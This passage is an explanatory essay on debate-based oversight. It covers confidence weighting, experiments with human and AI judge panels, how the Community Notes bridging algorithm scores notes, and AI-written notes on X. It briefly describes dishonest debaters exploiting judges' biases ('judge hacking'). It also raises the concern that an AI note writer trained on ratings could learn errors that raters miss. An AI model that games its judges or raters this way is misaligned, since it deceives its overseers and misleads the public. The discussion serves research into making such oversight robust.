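UK AISI lists confidence weighting among its open research questions. It suggests giving less weight either to a person's less confident choices or to all choices by people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Someone who is always sure and often wrong would gain influence under the method used in the debate experiment but lose it under the second option. However, identifying poorly calibrated people requires test questions with known answers, and a person may be well calibrated about aircraft but poorly calibrated about vaccines.

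### Discussion among human judges

If group members can talk, one who has noticed a decisive point can explain it to the others. Mercier and Sperber's account of reasoning gives some reason to expect this to help. Carro and colleagues tested it with 127 people, who read a debate, answered alone, and then joined a chat room with other judges for three to ten minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part.

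Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. Six people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and seven did the reverse. Among those with a false general belief, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion, while accuracy stayed at 48 per cent.

In another condition, 105 people each talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a net gain of three people that could easily be chance. Everybody in both conditions had already read a debate with three turns per side, so they may have heard few new arguments.

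Other research has found more benefit from discussion. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked for a minute made better collective judgments than people who had answered alone. They also cite Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, who found in 2019 that letting people influence one another increased accuracy and reduced polarization on political questions. Much of this research uses numerical estimates, where one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but there is less room for compromise when people choose between two answers.

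### Panels of AI judges

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata considered juries as a defence against "judge hacking", in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, their 2026 paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and proposes that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias the jurors share, however many jurors there are.

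Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of three and seven AI judges. As before, they assigned each judge a true or false general belief, and one belief always outnumbered the other by one judge. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, and each judge had a different age, background and other personal details.

Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. The results of discussion depended more on the type of panel. In panels of three Claude copies, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54 per cent of the time and majority judges 5 per cent.

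Deferring to the majority isn't necessarily a mistake, since other judges' opinions can be evidence. But these judges were no more likely to defer when they were wrong than when they were right.

| Minority judges who changed their answer | Held the right answer | Held the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude copies | 26% | 18% |
| Seven Claude copies | 17% | 9% |
| Three varied judges | 19% | 26% |
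| Seven varied judges | 11% | 28% |

In panels of Claude copies, judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected it. In varied panels, the reverse was true. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear with seven judges but not with three.

Discussion raised the accuracy of the varied seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while the accuracy of the panels of copies fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Requiring agreement reduced the accuracy of three-copy panels from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mainly because panels in which most judges held a true belief became less accurate.

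The varied panels had both several models and personal details, so either or both could have produced the benefit. Some of the models were also more accurate judges than Claude to begin with. The researchers didn't test simple voting in varied panels, which might have worked as well as discussion with less computation. Because these judges' beliefs were assigned, those that abandoned them may have been resolving conflicting instructions, as in the single-judge experiments.

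Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters could find, not only typical ones. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements their debaters defended, so the debaters couldn't search for claims that all the jurors would get wrong. Irving worries about the same gap between ordinary questions and those that trained debaters choose.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

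A panel can also make use of bias by giving more credit to verdicts that people's biases don't predict. Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts, works this way. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), even a note with many favourable ratings appears only if those ratings come from a sufficiently varied group of people and aren't what their partisan tendencies would predict.

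The system doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from which notes they have rated helpful in the past. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the model it fits to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The rater term accounts for people who rate almost everything helpful. The product of the viewpoints is large when a note suits the rater's outlook and negative when the two clash. The note term is what remains after the model has accounted for the other terms. A note appears publicly if its note term is at least 0.40, and the system marks it unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or lower. A note in between needs more ratings.

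Suppose a post claims that the lower speed limit had no effect, and two people, Ruth and Tom, rate notes about it. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is 0.2, both rater terms are 0, Ruth's viewpoint is +1 and Tom's is −1.

One note simply gives the injury figures for this city and others, with a link. Ruth and Tom both find it helpful, so

1 = 0.2 + note term + note viewpoint, for Ruth, and

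1 = 0.2 + note term − note viewpoint, for Tom.

The note's viewpoint must be 0 and its note term 0.8, so it passes. Another note gives the same figures but adds a jibe about selfish motorists. Ruth finds it helpful and Tom doesn't, so the left side of Tom's equation becomes 0. Solving the equations again gives this note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a note term of 0.3, which is too low to pass.

If 90 people like Ruth and 10 like Tom rated that second note, 90 per cent of them would call it helpful and it would pass a majority vote, but its note term would still be 0.3.

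The real system needs more than two ratings, and its estimates are smaller because the fitting procedure penalises large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on the rater and note terms as on the viewpoint terms. When viewpoint could explain a pattern of ratings, the model therefore tends to attribute more of the pattern to viewpoint and less to the note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) accordingly treats the note term as a measure of how helpful a note seems to people with diverse viewpoints.

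This method avoids the main obstacles to Irving's proposal because it needs neither known right answers nor an assumed error rate. It can reduce the influence of a bias that divides people, but not of one they share, because a shared bias raises or lowers everyone's ratings together and so becomes part of the note term. If a note's professional tone impressed both Ruth and Tom, the system would count that as agreement about its helpfulness. The method can also fail to rate a true note as helpful if one side refuses to accept it.

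Its record on accuracy is nonetheless good where researchers have checked it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The study gives little information about true notes the system failed to show. *Community Notes* (2025) observes that the rule doesn't correct omissions, and that critics object to how few notes appear. The share of notes that pass has generally been falling since May 2024.

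The same model could in principle be used for raters whose choices train AI systems. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of raters were doubters, and the false answer about the speed limit won 62 per cent of comparisons. Giving the two viewpoints equal weight would reduce this to 55 per cent, however many doubters took part. That would remove much of the majority's advantage but wouldn't identify the true answer.

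### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. This is a large test of AI assistance with raters who disagree, although they judge short notes rather than debates.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 13.1 per cent of an AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0 per cent of human notes. But about 1 per cent of the AI notes were given "unhelpful" status, compared with 4 per cent of human notes, and the average note terms were nearly the same. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the system penalises notes with few ratings. Its lower success rate may therefore reflect timing more than quality. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than 85 per cent of human writers.

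A later system did better. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that their own AI writer produced 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that reached "helpful" status, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings people gave. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written ones, so the system often added context where no human note had succeeded.

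These figures show that AI can write notes that people with different viewpoints accept, but they don't measure whether the notes are true. The distinction matters because the writer's developers trained parts of it on past ratings. It predicts which posts and notes are likely to succeed, discards weak drafts, and deletes published notes whose early ratings are poor. Learning from ratings rewards accuracy if raters notice errors, but it could also teach the writer to make mistakes that raters on both sides tend to miss. The study that found 97 per cent of notes to be accurate is from 2024, before AI writers joined.
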